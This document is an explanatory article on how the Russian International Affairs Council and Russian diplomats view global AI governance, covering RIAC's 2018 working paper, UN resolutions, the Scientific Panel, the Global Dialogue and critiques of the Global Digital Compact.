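# The Russian International Affairs Council on global AI governance and the United Nations

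## What is the Russian International Affairs Council, and whose views on AI does it publish?

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) is a think tank in Moscow that publishes research and commentary on foreign policy in Russian and English. It has covered artificial intelligence since at least 2018, and its authors often ask who should write the rules for a technology in which the United States and China lead. Several of them want governments to negotiate those rules at the United Nations. The Council is close to the Russian state, so readers have to work out whether this argument is the view of the government, the Council or only the individual author.

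### Founders, leadership and money

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the creation of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) on 2 February 2010 (order No. 59-rp). Ignatov's *BRICS Expansion and Prospects for BRICS Cooperation in the Digital Economy* (2024), a RIAC policy brief, lists five founders in its front matter: the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, and the news agency Interfax. The Council began work in July 2011 with a meeting in the Foreign Ministry's Reception House. According to RIAC's *Russian International Affairs Council set to work*, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov read out an address there in which Medvedev set the Council's mission: to promote international studies in Russia, improve the training of foreign policy specialists, and connect Russian research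 organisations with think tanks abroad.

Lavrov still chaired the Board of Trustees in 2024. RIAC's president at the time, Igor Ivanov, had been foreign minister from 1998 to 2004 and then secretary of Russia's Security Council until 2007. Ivan Timofeev was director general, and his predecessor, Andrei Kortunov, had stayed on as research adviser. In a tenth-anniversary tribute that RIAC published, Lavrov wrote that his ministry enjoyed "close relations of meaningful engagement and partnership" with the Council.

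There is less evidence about RIAC's funding. *Development of Public Diplomacy in Russia* (Ćwiek-Karpowicz, 2010), a bulletin from Poland's institute of international affairs, reported that the federal budget would supply most of the funding for RIAC and a sister body, the Gorchakov Foundation. The Foreign Ministry was to draw up both charters and name the governing bodies. This was the plan when they were founded, and the state's share of the funding may have changed since.

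RIAC's *General Information* describes the Council as a "non-profit academic and diplomatic think tank" and as a link between the state, scholars, business and civil society. In its Russian publications, the Council adds that it takes an active part in public diplomacy and presents the Russian vision of global problems on international platforms. This diplomatic role goes beyond research and gives a reason to expect that RIAC will seldom choose authors or topics far outside what the Foreign Ministry finds acceptable, though it doesn't follow that each author is told what to write.

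### What counts as a RIAC view

RIAC's working papers and policy briefs are its most formal output. They have numbers and the Council's name on the cover, and RIAC's own staff edit them. Each includes a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's own and may differ from the Council's. For example, Alexander Ignatov works at RANEPA, a state academy in Moscow, and his policy brief gives only his own views. But a working paper does show that senior people at the Council thought its subject worth the effort. Ivanov was editor-in-chief of the 2018 paper on AI.

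The articles that RIAC commissions from outside experts for its website are tied even more loosely to the Council's own views. Examples include Martirosyan's piece on UN governance of AI and Zinovieva's on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text of 2024 on digital cooperation. Such an article is good evidence of what its author thinks, but it becomes evidence about the Council only when many authors argue the same way over several years. RIAC also reposts other bodies' texts, such as the "Rewiring" report, and a repost is evidence of little beyond an editor's interest.

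Reports of RIAC's events need to be treated separately, because serving officials speak at them. When a presidential envoy argues for the UN at a RIAC round table, that is the view of a Russian official speaking at an event RIAC hosted.

### Who can make rules, and which rules bind

Much of the debate among these authors is about two ways of making rules. Under intergovernmental (or multilateral) governance, states negotiate and decide. Multistakeholder governance also includes companies, civil society groups and academics, as in the bodies that coordinate the internet's domain names. A government that distrusts American technology companies has reason to prefer intergovernmental governance, because the multistakeholder kind gives those companies a role in making the rules.

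The rules themselves may be treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, or soft law: recommendations, declarations and codes that guide conduct without legal force. A call for rules "at the UN" leaves open which of these the speaker wants, and the UN's organs differ a good deal in what they can deliver:

- The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can debate almost anything, create new bodies and adopt the text of a treaty for states to join. Its resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations.
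- The Security Council can take decisions that bind every member state, but its remit is international peace and security. Any of its five permanent members, Russia among them, can veto a decision.
- The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff, appoints expert groups, publishes proposals and can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council. He has no power to make rules for states.
- UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, can adopt conventions and recommendations through its member states. Its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is soft law.

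RIAC's writing on technology also refers often to digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control the data, networks, platforms and AI systems used on its territory. Ignatov describes it as independence in the digital realm and the ability to run one's own information policy at home and abroad. He explains that in Russia and China this leads to strict requirements to store user data inside the country and to the removal of "undesirable" material, which he describes as mainly extremist and terrorist. Brazil and South Africa put much less weight on controlling content. His account of India suggests that the category of undesirable material can be broader, since most of the more than 55,000 websites that the authorities there blocked between 2015 and 2023 were independent news outlets.

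### Working Paper 44

RIAC's early AI events dealt mostly with security. At OpenTalks.AI 2.0, which RIAC called the largest AI forum in Russia, the Council co-organised a session on AI and global security, and one of its themes was how to avoid a new arms race. The same concern appears throughout Working Paper 44, a sixty-page collection of essays by Karelov, Karliuk and colleagues (2018), *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and Social Consequences of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies"). Only one of the five authors, Nikolai Markotkin, worked for RIAC. The others were two technology entrepreneurs, a legal scholar in Moscow and a researcher at the Technical University of Dortmund.

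According to the introduction, treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the development of military AI remains in a "grey zone" of international law. The introduction offers little hope that this gap will be closed, because the temptation to get ahead is too strong for states to take humanitarian considerations seriously.

Dmitry Sheftelovich, the Dortmund researcher, examined the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, the one place where states were already negotiating. By early 2018 the talks had produced no mutual obligations. He gave three causes: autonomous weapons were hard to define, some air and missile defence systems already in service would fit a likely definition, and states did not want to give up a promising technology. He still saw a case for limits, because autonomous systems could threaten strategic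 stability by escalating a conflict beyond anyone's control. But he doubted that export controls would work, because program code has civilian uses everywhere and scientists would resist any attempt to restrict its publication. A cruise missile, by contrast, is recognisable to an inspector and has a range limited by physics.

Anton Kolonin, a software developer who teaches at Novosibirsk State University, went further, calling for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with measures to verify it, and for rules between states on the openness of AI algorithms. International bodies, governments and private individuals would be able to audit the systems independently. The openness proposal is the paper's only one for international rules on AI beyond weapons. Kolonin gave it one bullet point and did not say which institution would draft or enforce the rules. He cited SingularityNET,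 an open-source AI platform he helped design, as an example of progress.

The longest essay, by the entrepreneur Sergei Karelov, barely considers common rules. Karelov saw governments turning to "AI nationalism", in which each puts its own economic and military interests first, and to "AI nationalisation", in which the state merges its aims and resources with those of private firms on the Chinese model. In his view, every country except the United States and China was an outsider in this race, and even France, Germany, India and South Korea faced becoming "AI colonies" that supplied data to the leaders as earlier colonies had supplied gold and silver. Later RIAC authors made a similar complaint, which they called digital neocolonialism. Karelov did not offer sovereignty as a remedy, arguing that companies, investors and students had tied the American and Chinese industries together so closely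 that technological sovereignty had practically disappeared, even for the United States.

His treatment of the UN is careless. He wrote that 116 AI specialists had appealed to the UN in August to ban autonomous weapons and that the UN was still silent, but Sheftelovich's essay in the same volume describes UN talks on these weapons. He also placed the appeal after a pledge of July 2018, though the sources in his footnotes date it to August 2017.

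The lawyer Maxim Karliuk wrote the volume's last section, "National and international regulation", which covers South Korea, France and the European Union. His main international example is a non-binding 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics, which proposed a register of advanced robots and a code of ethics for their designers. This 2018 RIAC paper on the international consequences of AI discussed the UN only as a venue for arms control, and nobody in it argued that the UN should govern AI in general.

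### The draft convention of 2019

On 20 May 2019 the Council hosted a discussion of a draft Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence and published an account of the discussion (RIAC, 2019). A model convention is a proposed treaty text that has no force until states adopt it. Its two authors came from outside the government. Andrey Neznamov directed Robopravo, a research centre on the law of robotics, and Victor Naumov was a partner at the international law firm Dentons. They wanted a set of "dynamic rules" on the ethical and legal sides of the technology, and argued for a convention because the technology was important and existing national and international law was weak.

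Andrey Krutskikh, the Russian president's special representative for international cooperation on information security, argued that legal standards for AI and robotics would be effective if states developed them under UN auspices. In his view, the General Assembly's adoption of Russia's resolution on information security showed that the UN was a suitable place to discuss information and communication technologies.

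The precedent is weaker evidence than he suggested. It shows that the Assembly will take up a digital subject when Russia proposes one. But Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so adopting one is little indication of whether states would accept binding rules.

Ilya Rogachev, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for new challenges and threats, raised this difficulty. He noted that states were studying robotics and AI as weapons and might find it hard to agree on universal rules in areas close to their national interests. His doubt about the outcome did not strictly contradict Krutskikh's recommendation of a venue, but it came from a senior Russian diplomat, and a better venue would not remove it. Sheftelovich's account of the weapons talks supports Rogachev, because those negotiators already had a UN forum and had agreed on nothing binding.

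Vladimir Ovchinsky, an adviser to the interior minister, raised a second difficulty for Krutskikh. He argued that treating AI purely as a branch of information and communication technology was not enough, and that its regulation needed separate work. If he was right, the information security resolution was a weaker guide than Krutskikh supposed. The participants did not settle whether AI and robotics formed a distinct type of technology or belonged to an existing one.

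Neznamov and Naumov believed that the word "robot" had no unified definition and never would, so Article 3 of their draft convention gave the term whatever meaning was generally accepted in a particular country or for a particular model of robot. Where that failed, the reader was to turn to international standards, in particular ISO 8373:2012, a vocabulary of robotics. This is practical for lawyers who want to get started, but if each country's usage fixes the scope of the treaty, two parties can sign the same article and take on different duties. RIAC warned that vague terms could become a "stumbling block" in the debate over the convention. Elena Seredkina, a philosopher from Perm, pointed to an alternative in Germany, where lawmakers regulate specific technologies, such as driverless vehicles and robot nurses, instead of covering the whole field with one law.

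Neznamov and Naumov planned to revise the text, present it at RIAC's second AI conference, and send it to the Foreign Ministry and international organisations.

### Microsoft at the table, and Russia behind

Vladislav Shershulsky, Microsoft's technology policy director, was among those who discussed the draft. In October of the same year, the Council hosted a lecture on AI and human rights by Steve Crown, a Microsoft vice president and deputy general counsel (RIAC, 2019). Another Microsoft executive, Andrey Kolosovsky, was a RIAC member and took part in its Moscow conference on AI. The Council was evidently willing to hear from a large American company on AI ethics and law, whatever its authors wrote about dependence on such companies. These two 2019 events predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so they don't show what contacts RIAC has had with Western firms since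 then.

RIAC's technical authors worried more about Russia's dependence on other countries than about treaties. Shumsky, a physicist at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, warned on RIAC's website that Russia could end up exporting raw data alongside crude oil, while richer economies kept the advanced technology and the profits. He argued that the sovereignty of countries that fell behind would be "largely illusory", because others would make the major economic decisions without them. He wanted Russia to build several dozen high-technology companies large enough to rank among the world's biggest.

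At the end of 2021 Kolonin returned to the subject in a review of recent progress. He used the term "super-deep" neural networks for the very large models that American companies had pioneered and Chinese companies were now building too, such as Alibaba's M6, with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training). He concluded that Russia "cannot hope to aspire for global leadership with its current lag" in developing and deploying such models, and that it needed its own software, computing equipment and training data to catch up. RIAC used this sentence to summarise his article on its AI project page, without his name beside it, which makes one developer's judgement look like the Council's own.

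Kolonin doubted that ever larger networks would lead to real intelligence. He still saw an opening for Russia in hybrid systems that join neural networks to explicit logic, a field in which he thought Russian mathematicians were strong. The leading models of 2026 have come from American and Chinese companies, which built them with the large networks he distrusted. On weapons, he repeated his call for a complete ban and added that the states "leading in AI and arms races" should negotiate it within the UN. He named those states as Russia, the United States and China, although he ruled out Russian leadership in the largest models in the same article.

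## Why do RIAC authors want AI rules made at the UN, and has the UN delivered?

In 2025 Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, argued on the Council's website that states were writing rival sets of AI rules and that the UN was the place to coordinate them. The 2018 working paper had not made this argument. Martirosyan wrote after 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly created two AI bodies, and before one of them first met that September. The UN now has the forum she described, but it can't make binding rules, and in November 2026 member states split over a Russian text supporting it.

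### From concentrated technology to a universal forum

Martirosyan begins with market power, using a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, to describe an emerging oligopoly. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of the global cloud and data storage market. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia held about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips AI developers depend on. She argues that companies of that size in effect set the rules for the whole sector.

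States then compete over the formal rules, each promoting a model that suits its interests and values. Her examples are the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process for developers of advanced systems, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights. She considers none of them comprehensive. Most serve a region or a bloc, and G7 members helped shape many of them while much of the developing world stayed outside. Rules written this way may not fit together, which she calls fragmentation.

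She spends the least time on the last step of her argument, why fragmentation calls for rules made at the UN. She calls the UN a "universal platform" for coordinating national approaches, presumably because every state belongs to it, and then turns to its record. Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, made the official case more bluntly in Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026), arguing that only the UN could ensure equality between states in talks on AI and respect for non-interference in their affairs.

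Her starting point is sound. In its 2026 preliminary report, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimated that the United States had 75% of the computing capacity of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China had 15%. The worry is also shared outside Russia. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes the same combination of concentrated computing power, data and talent with uncoordinated rules.

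The argument that concentration leads to rival rules is weaker. The European Union passed the first comprehensive AI law although American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading general-purpose models, and the United States, which has most of the computing power, wants as little regulation as possible. Anton Tamarovich heads a laboratory on AI trends at Moscow's Higher School of Economics and wrote for RIAC after the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. He argued that rules diverge because countries have different political philosophies, economic interests and views of the state's role (Tamarovich, 2026). He quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying, "We categorically reject global AI governance." If Tamarovich is right, countries will still disagree in a forum that includes everyone.

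### UNESCO's Recommendation

The UN's earliest broad text on AI is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021 after two years of drafting. As Pankova (2023) summarises in *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*, the Recommendation requires ethical standards at every stage of a system's life, from research to commercial use, and sets out 11 policy areas, including data protection, the environment, gender equality, education and health. UNESCO later added a questionnaire that measures how ready a country is to apply the text, and an assessment that buyers can use to check AI systems against it.

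Russia wanted to take part in this from the start. In April 2019, TASS reported that Lavrov expected the Russian Committee for Bioethics to join the drafting. At a Moscow conference in October 2023, Tatiana Dovgalenko of Russia's UNESCO commission said that Russia had actively supported the new principles and had begun to apply them through a national code of AI ethics even before they were adopted. A Kremlin official, S. A. Zakharova, told the same conference that the code had more than 250 signatories, 19 of them foreign organisations, and that each had appointed an "ethics commissioner". These are officials' accounts of their own work, and the number of signatories is little evidence of how companies behave. The accounts do show that the government was content with a voluntary UN text that it could carry out through a voluntary code at home.

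RIAC's authors say surprisingly little about the UNESCO Recommendation. Martirosyan gives it part of one sentence, calling it the first universal set of ethical principles for AI, and Tamarovich mentions UNESCO only in a list of bodies whose principles the New Delhi summit repeated. Yet the Recommendation is useful evidence for her argument, partly because the United States, which leads the AI industry, was not a UNESCO member when it was adopted. The United States rejoined only in July 2023, which Pankova attributes to China's growing influence over AI norms there.

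### The expert body and the suspicion of a bypass

Secretary-General António Guterres announced the High-Level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, universities and companies, and they delivered their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Martirosyan lists its seven recommendations:

- an independent international scientific panel
- a regular dialogue on AI governance
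- an exchange for AI standards
- a global network for building skills and capacity
- a global system for AI data
- a global AI fund
- an AI office within the UN.

The Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025. Martirosyan and Karaseva (2026) report in a conference presentation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance at the Global Level*, that the standards exchange also exists, as a single access point to the standards of four technical bodies. The fund has faced more difficulty. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the idea as attractive on paper but facing substantial barriers, including American cuts to UN funding.

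Martirosyan credits the final report with directly influencing several Assembly resolutions. But both of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions on civilian AI came before that report, so at most the interim version of December 2023 could have influenced them. Her claim fits the August 2025 resolution much better.

The Advisory Body's speed made her suspicious. She thought the aim might be to advance the main recommendations through experts, "bypassing the intergovernmental mechanism at the first stage", where governments might have fought over them. Her only evidence was the pace of the work. She was right that experts wrote first and states negotiated afterwards, but Russia had access to the expert stage. According to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Discussion on the Interim report "Governing AI for Humanity"* (2024), the centre's director, A. V. Abramova, sat on the Advisory Body. In February 2024 the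 centre, which belongs to the Foreign Ministry's university, brought federal officials, companies and researchers together to discuss the interim report.

One seat among 39 experts does not replace a negotiation, and a government that wants states to decide can fairly object to joining only after others have set the agenda. But the experts could only make proposals, and the panel and the dialogue were created only after member states agreed on their terms.

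### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus on 21 March 2024. Martirosyan attributes the American initiative largely to criticism of the Bletchley summit. China followed in July with a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, pointed to the widening gap between developed and developing countries and called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", as Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported.

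Martirosyan contrasts the two resolutions too sharply, reading the American one as a call for safe and trustworthy systems and the Chinese one as a call for fair access. The American resolution's full title ends with "for sustainable development", and UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes an appeal to close "the digital gap within and between nations". The United States also supported the Chinese text. In 2024 the two leading AI powers could still agree at the UN, at least on recommendations that covered only civilian AI and obliged nobody to share chips or models.

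### Resolution 79/325

Martirosyan regards resolution 79/325, of 26 August 2025, as the institutional core of AI governance at the UN. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their annual reports on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

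States agreed on the resolution by consensus but valued different things in it. According to the United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 developing countries and China and stressed sovereignty, equity and help with building capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the Panel's scientific independence and the "multi-stakeholder nature" of the Dialogue. Companies and civil society groups take part in the Dialogue alongside states, but Martirosyan at one point calls it an "intergovernmental track", which makes it sound closer to Moscow's preferred model than it is.

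The resolution covers only civilian AI. Martirosyan considers this sensible because it keeps disputes over weapons from blocking everything else. Military AI remains with the UN Disarmament Commission and the experts who discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Chatham House saw a difficulty, since the resolution leaves open how to treat a model that may serve both civilian and military purposes.

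Martirosyan also suspected that the separate civilian track might be an attempt to split up the UN's wider negotiations on information technology and move politically sensitive questions away from the main debate. She presented no evidence for this, and AI may simply need separate treatment, as the interior minister's adviser had argued at RIAC's 2019 discussion.

The more serious objection to the new bodies is that they are, in Chatham House's judgment, "mostly powerless", because the Panel can't prescribe and the Dialogue can't enforce. Their secretariat was also likely to depend on voluntary contributions, some of them from the technology companies whose influence they are supposed to offset. Chatham House still thought the bodies worth having, because non-binding norms can matter and no other forum on AI includes so many countries. Member states will review both bodies in 2028.

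### Three scenarios

Martirosyan did not predict which way this would go. She set out three possibilities, from the most hopeful to the least.

| Scenario | What would happen | The UN's role |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated unification | The Panel's reports give states a shared body of evidence. The Dialogue moves from exchanging positions to agreeing minimum mandatory rules, in a UN declaration with a protocol or a package of harmonised standards. | The centre where states agree common rules |
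| Soft polycentricity | Major powers keep their own models but agree on how to make them compatible, through guidelines, voluntary codes and technical standards. Habits such as risk assessment and human supervision may harden into custom. | Coordinator and "referee" |
| Fragmentation | Several regulatory zones form, each with its own mandatory requirements. States cooperate only on narrow matters, such as notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. | A thin connection through reports and meetings |

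She attached no dates or probabilities, so events can't refute the scheme. They can show which signs have appeared.

The Panel has begun to do its part. In its preliminary report of July 2026, it found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to evaluate the most capable models. The Panel described the dozens of governance tools in use worldwide as fragmented and concentrated in the hands of a few corporations, which is close to Martirosyan's diagnosis. It also said that governments need evidence before they make serious decisions but may get it too late, because AI develops faster than the evidence accumulates. A yearly report can't fully solve that problem.

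The Dialogue met in Geneva the same month. The Russian Foreign Ministry's board had given "special attention" to the two new bodies at a meeting on AI in December 2025, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). In Geneva the Russian delegation showcased Russian AI more than it proposed rules. According to the legal news agency RAPSI (July 2026), it presented a "digital twin" of Moscow for managing the city and models that predict the risk of cancer, and warned that AI lets many more people carry out cyberattacks. It also presented Russian legislation and said it was ready to help shape the international agenda.

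Alimov, the deputy minister, told Sputnik that the Dialogue had already given every state a chance to be heard. Elina Sidorenko, an MGIMO professor and member of the delegation, sounded less satisfied. She wanted Russian experts and non-governmental organisations to work out a position that others might be ready to hear "in the future", and added that Russia might still manage to have its say. Her remark suggests that taking part in a universal forum had not yet brought Russia much influence.

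Unification would require the Dialogue to go beyond exchanges of this kind. Guterres asked for something similar on 23 November 2026, calling on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

Within days, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution on the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of civilian AI, and called for technology transfer and stronger digital sovereignty. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant (November 2026). Brazil, China, Egypt and India voted in favour, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026). Russian reports give 42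 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, blamed Western states for the division. He said they objected to giving priority to developing countries and to expressing concern about a few companies and states controlling technology, RAPSI reported (November 2026). The opponents gave other reasons. The European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before states had discussed the substance, and the United States thought it favoured particular technologies. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

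Chumakov's own account gives these complaints some support. He acknowledged that during the negotiations states had accused Russia of creating parallel talks, quoting selectively from the Dialogue co-chairs' summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia removed the most disputed passages but still failed to win consensus. Some developing countries had reservations too. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the two bodies' existing mandates, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

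Resolution 79/325 had passed by consensus 15 months earlier. Only 79 of the UN's 193 members supported a follow-up that created no new duties, so a binding framework within a year looks very unlikely. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026.

Independent oversight would be harder still. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, chief researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was unlikely. His comments didn't appear in a RIAC publication, so they don't count as RIAC analysis. According to RT's summary (2026), he said verification would be technically almost impossible because developers may keep advanced work secret, the technology spreads fast among huge numbers of users, and the same software can serve civilian and military ends inside many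 different systems. Sheftelovich made a similar point about program code and export controls in RIAC's 2018 paper.

Kozyulin's reasons apply more strongly to the use of AI than to the training of the largest models. Training needs big data centres, and if two countries have about 90% of the leading capacity, inspectors would have relatively few places to visit. But the inspectors would need the consent of Washington and Beijing, and the American position Tamarovich quoted gives little reason to expect it.

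That leaves the two less ambitious scenarios, and there are signs of both. In New Delhi, 91 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, endorsed a declaration of shared principles that carries no funding or obligations, which fits soft polycentricity. Binding law looks more like fragmentation. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider with customers in the EU, wherever the company is based, and China has its own strict rules on where data must stay. Tamarovich concluded that fragmentation was the "new normal" and that coalitions of countries working on technical standards were more realistic than a global consensus. He still described the UN as the only international institution with universal recognition. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses the same phrase and welcomes the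 prospect.

Martirosyan has moved some way in this direction herself. In 2025 she listed soft polycentricity, a network of partly compatible regimes in place of a single architecture, among the risks. In July 2026, at a conference of the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva, she and Karaseva presented it as a good outcome if states managed it well. "No single regulator is emerging," they wrote. In their view, norms already existed and the problem was a lack of coordination. They proposed yearly comparisons of the main frameworks, joint mandates for UN agencies, paid places for poorer countries, legal safeguards and published measures of progress. States could do all of this without a treaty, and it would leave the United States, China and the EU free to keep their own rules.

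## What do RIAC authors and Russian diplomats reject in the UN's own texts?

Russia wants AI rules made at the UN, but it has refused to support two UN texts on the subject. In September 2024 it did not join the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, which covers civilian AI and other digital matters. Three months later it opposed General Assembly resolution 79/239, the Assembly's first on military AI in general. Writing for RIAC, Elena Zinovieva set out the case against the Compact, and Russian diplomats raised the objections to the resolution.

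### Zinovieva's case against the Compact

Zinovieva, a professor at MGIMO, published *What's Wrong with the Global Digital Compact* on RIAC's website in late 2024. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on peace, development and UN reform that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. Zinovieva's main complaint is that the Compact puts companies, academics and NGOs on almost the same footing as states. She thinks this helps the West, because Western companies dominate the technology and NGOs from poorer countries can't get the money to take part unless they accept a Western agenda.

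One of her examples is the internet's address system. A US-registered subsidiary of the non-profit ICANN manages domain names and blocks of IP addresses. Russia wants this work under international control. The Compact calls for internet governance to stay global and to involve governments, business and civil society. She thinks this leaves Washington's influence intact.

Zinovieva also objects to the growing role of the UN secretariat. In 2018 Secretary-General Guterres set up a panel on digital cooperation, chaired by Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma. He later created the post of technology envoy, and in 2021 he proposed the Compact. Zinovieva believes that UN officials gained influence over the text at the expense of governments. Martirosyan had a similar suspicion about the Advisory Body on AI, though both that body and the 2018 panel had a Russian member.

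Zinovieva quotes Foreign Minister Lavrov as saying that the Pact was prepared "without a single plenary round of talks" and under the control of "Western manipulators". But she also describes three drafts of the Compact and difficult negotiations, in which Russia disagreed with Western states on some points and with the developing countries of the G77 on others, so the complaint is really about the lack of a session with all states present.

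Her charge that the Compact takes a Western view of human rights is harder to assess, because she doesn't name a right that it misstates or propose other wording. Her evidence is mostly that "gender" appears 35 times, "sovereignty" 4 times and "intervention" once. She counted words in the whole Pact for the Future, which also deals with poverty, peace and the Security Council, so the figures are weak evidence about the Compact in particular. Word counts also don't measure how much weight a principle has, since one clause reaffirming the UN Charter covers sovereignty for the entire document. A youth representative from the United States used the same method at the summit and reached a different conclusion. According to the UN's meeting record, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, she contrasted nearly 300 uses of terms like "sustainable development" with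 fewer than 60 of words like "children" and "Earth", and called the result "green colonialism".

Zinovieva is more persuasive on what the Compact leaves out. The Compact treats the digital divide as a shortage of connections and skills. She wanted it to also address digital neocolonialism, by which she means that a few large Western companies resist competition, restrict technology transfer and make developing countries depend on them for data and innovation. A country could connect every village to the internet and still rent all its computing power from abroad. But her definition covers only Western companies. When two networks of civil society groups from the developing world made a similar complaint about AI to the Global Dialogue in July 2026, they blamed "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations", as CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*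 (2026) reports.

She accepts much of the Compact. She agrees that closing the digital divide should come first, and she finds the recommendation on labelling AI-generated content timely. She calls the labelling mandatory, but the Compact is non-binding and can't require it. She also counts the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue among the "necessary steps" that Russian experts support. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, trace both bodies to the Compact in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Russia had refused to join the Compact, but in November 2026 it asked the Assembly to back the two bodies.

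### What the 143 votes were for

The United Nations record shows that the Assembly adopted the Pact, including the Compact, without a vote. Zinovieva mistakenly writes that it adopted the Pact and its annexes "as 143 states voted in its favor". Those votes were for an earlier motion by the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, to take no action on a Russian amendment. Such a motion disposes of an amendment without a vote on its content. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia against it.

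JURIST's legal news report *UN General Assembly adopts Pact for the Future* (2024) contains the same error. The Russian state agency TASS correctly reported that 143 countries had supported declining the amendment.

Zinovieva also misdescribes the amendment, saying it called the Pact itself a UN intervention in states' internal affairs. The proposed paragraph, in the UN General Assembly's *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024), was milder. Its sponsors wanted to reaffirm that governments make the UN's decisions, and to reaffirm the Charter's rule that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. They also wanted the Secretary-General to report on whether the UN was complying and where its work overlapped.

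More states had doubts about the Compact than voted with Russia. The 143 states that voted for the African motion wanted to end the argument over this paragraph, but they didn't necessarily like the Compact. Its adoption without a vote doesn't show that they did, because a state can let a text pass while disliking parts of it. Mexico seconded the motion and complained that Russia had never raised its amendment during the negotiations, but added that it too had hoped to propose changes. China, Cuba, Malaysia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained, according to the Armenian news site 1lurer (2024).

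### Why developing countries went along

Zinovieva gives several reasons why most developing countries accepted a Compact that, in her view, serves the West. They cared most about the digital divide, they wanted to support Guterres in reforming the UN, and the text wasn't binding. They also couldn't reject the Compact without rejecting the Pact it was attached to.

Her source for the first reason is the Global South Alliance's *Position on the Global Digital Compact and the Summit of the Future* (2024). The Alliance is a network of 26 civil society organisations, not a group of governments. Six digital-rights groups wrote the statement four months before the vote, and they noted that it didn't represent the views of all the members. It is weak evidence of why governments acted as they did. It is also an odd source for her to use, because she thinks the UN listens too much to NGOs.

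Governments' statements on the day better support her point about the package. Neither Congo nor Mexico argued that the Compact was right in every detail. Congo appealed for unity in the face of many challenges, and Mexico would have liked to change the text but accepted it because it laid a foundation for the UN's future work.

Her account still gives too little weight to the possibility that developing countries wanted the Compact. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries in Geneva, has no reason to flatter Western companies. Its *Global Digital Compact* (2025) described the text as a remarkable step forward in representation and coordination, but also found considerable confusion about how the Compact fitted with existing UN work, a criticism similar to the concern about duplication in Russia's amendment. In July 2026 the South Centre's *Statement to 1st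 Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for the Compact's "effective implementation", with financing and measurable progress. If developing countries had accepted the Compact only to secure the Pact, their own think tank would be unlikely to ask for money to implement it almost two years later.

### Keeping the Compact out of later texts

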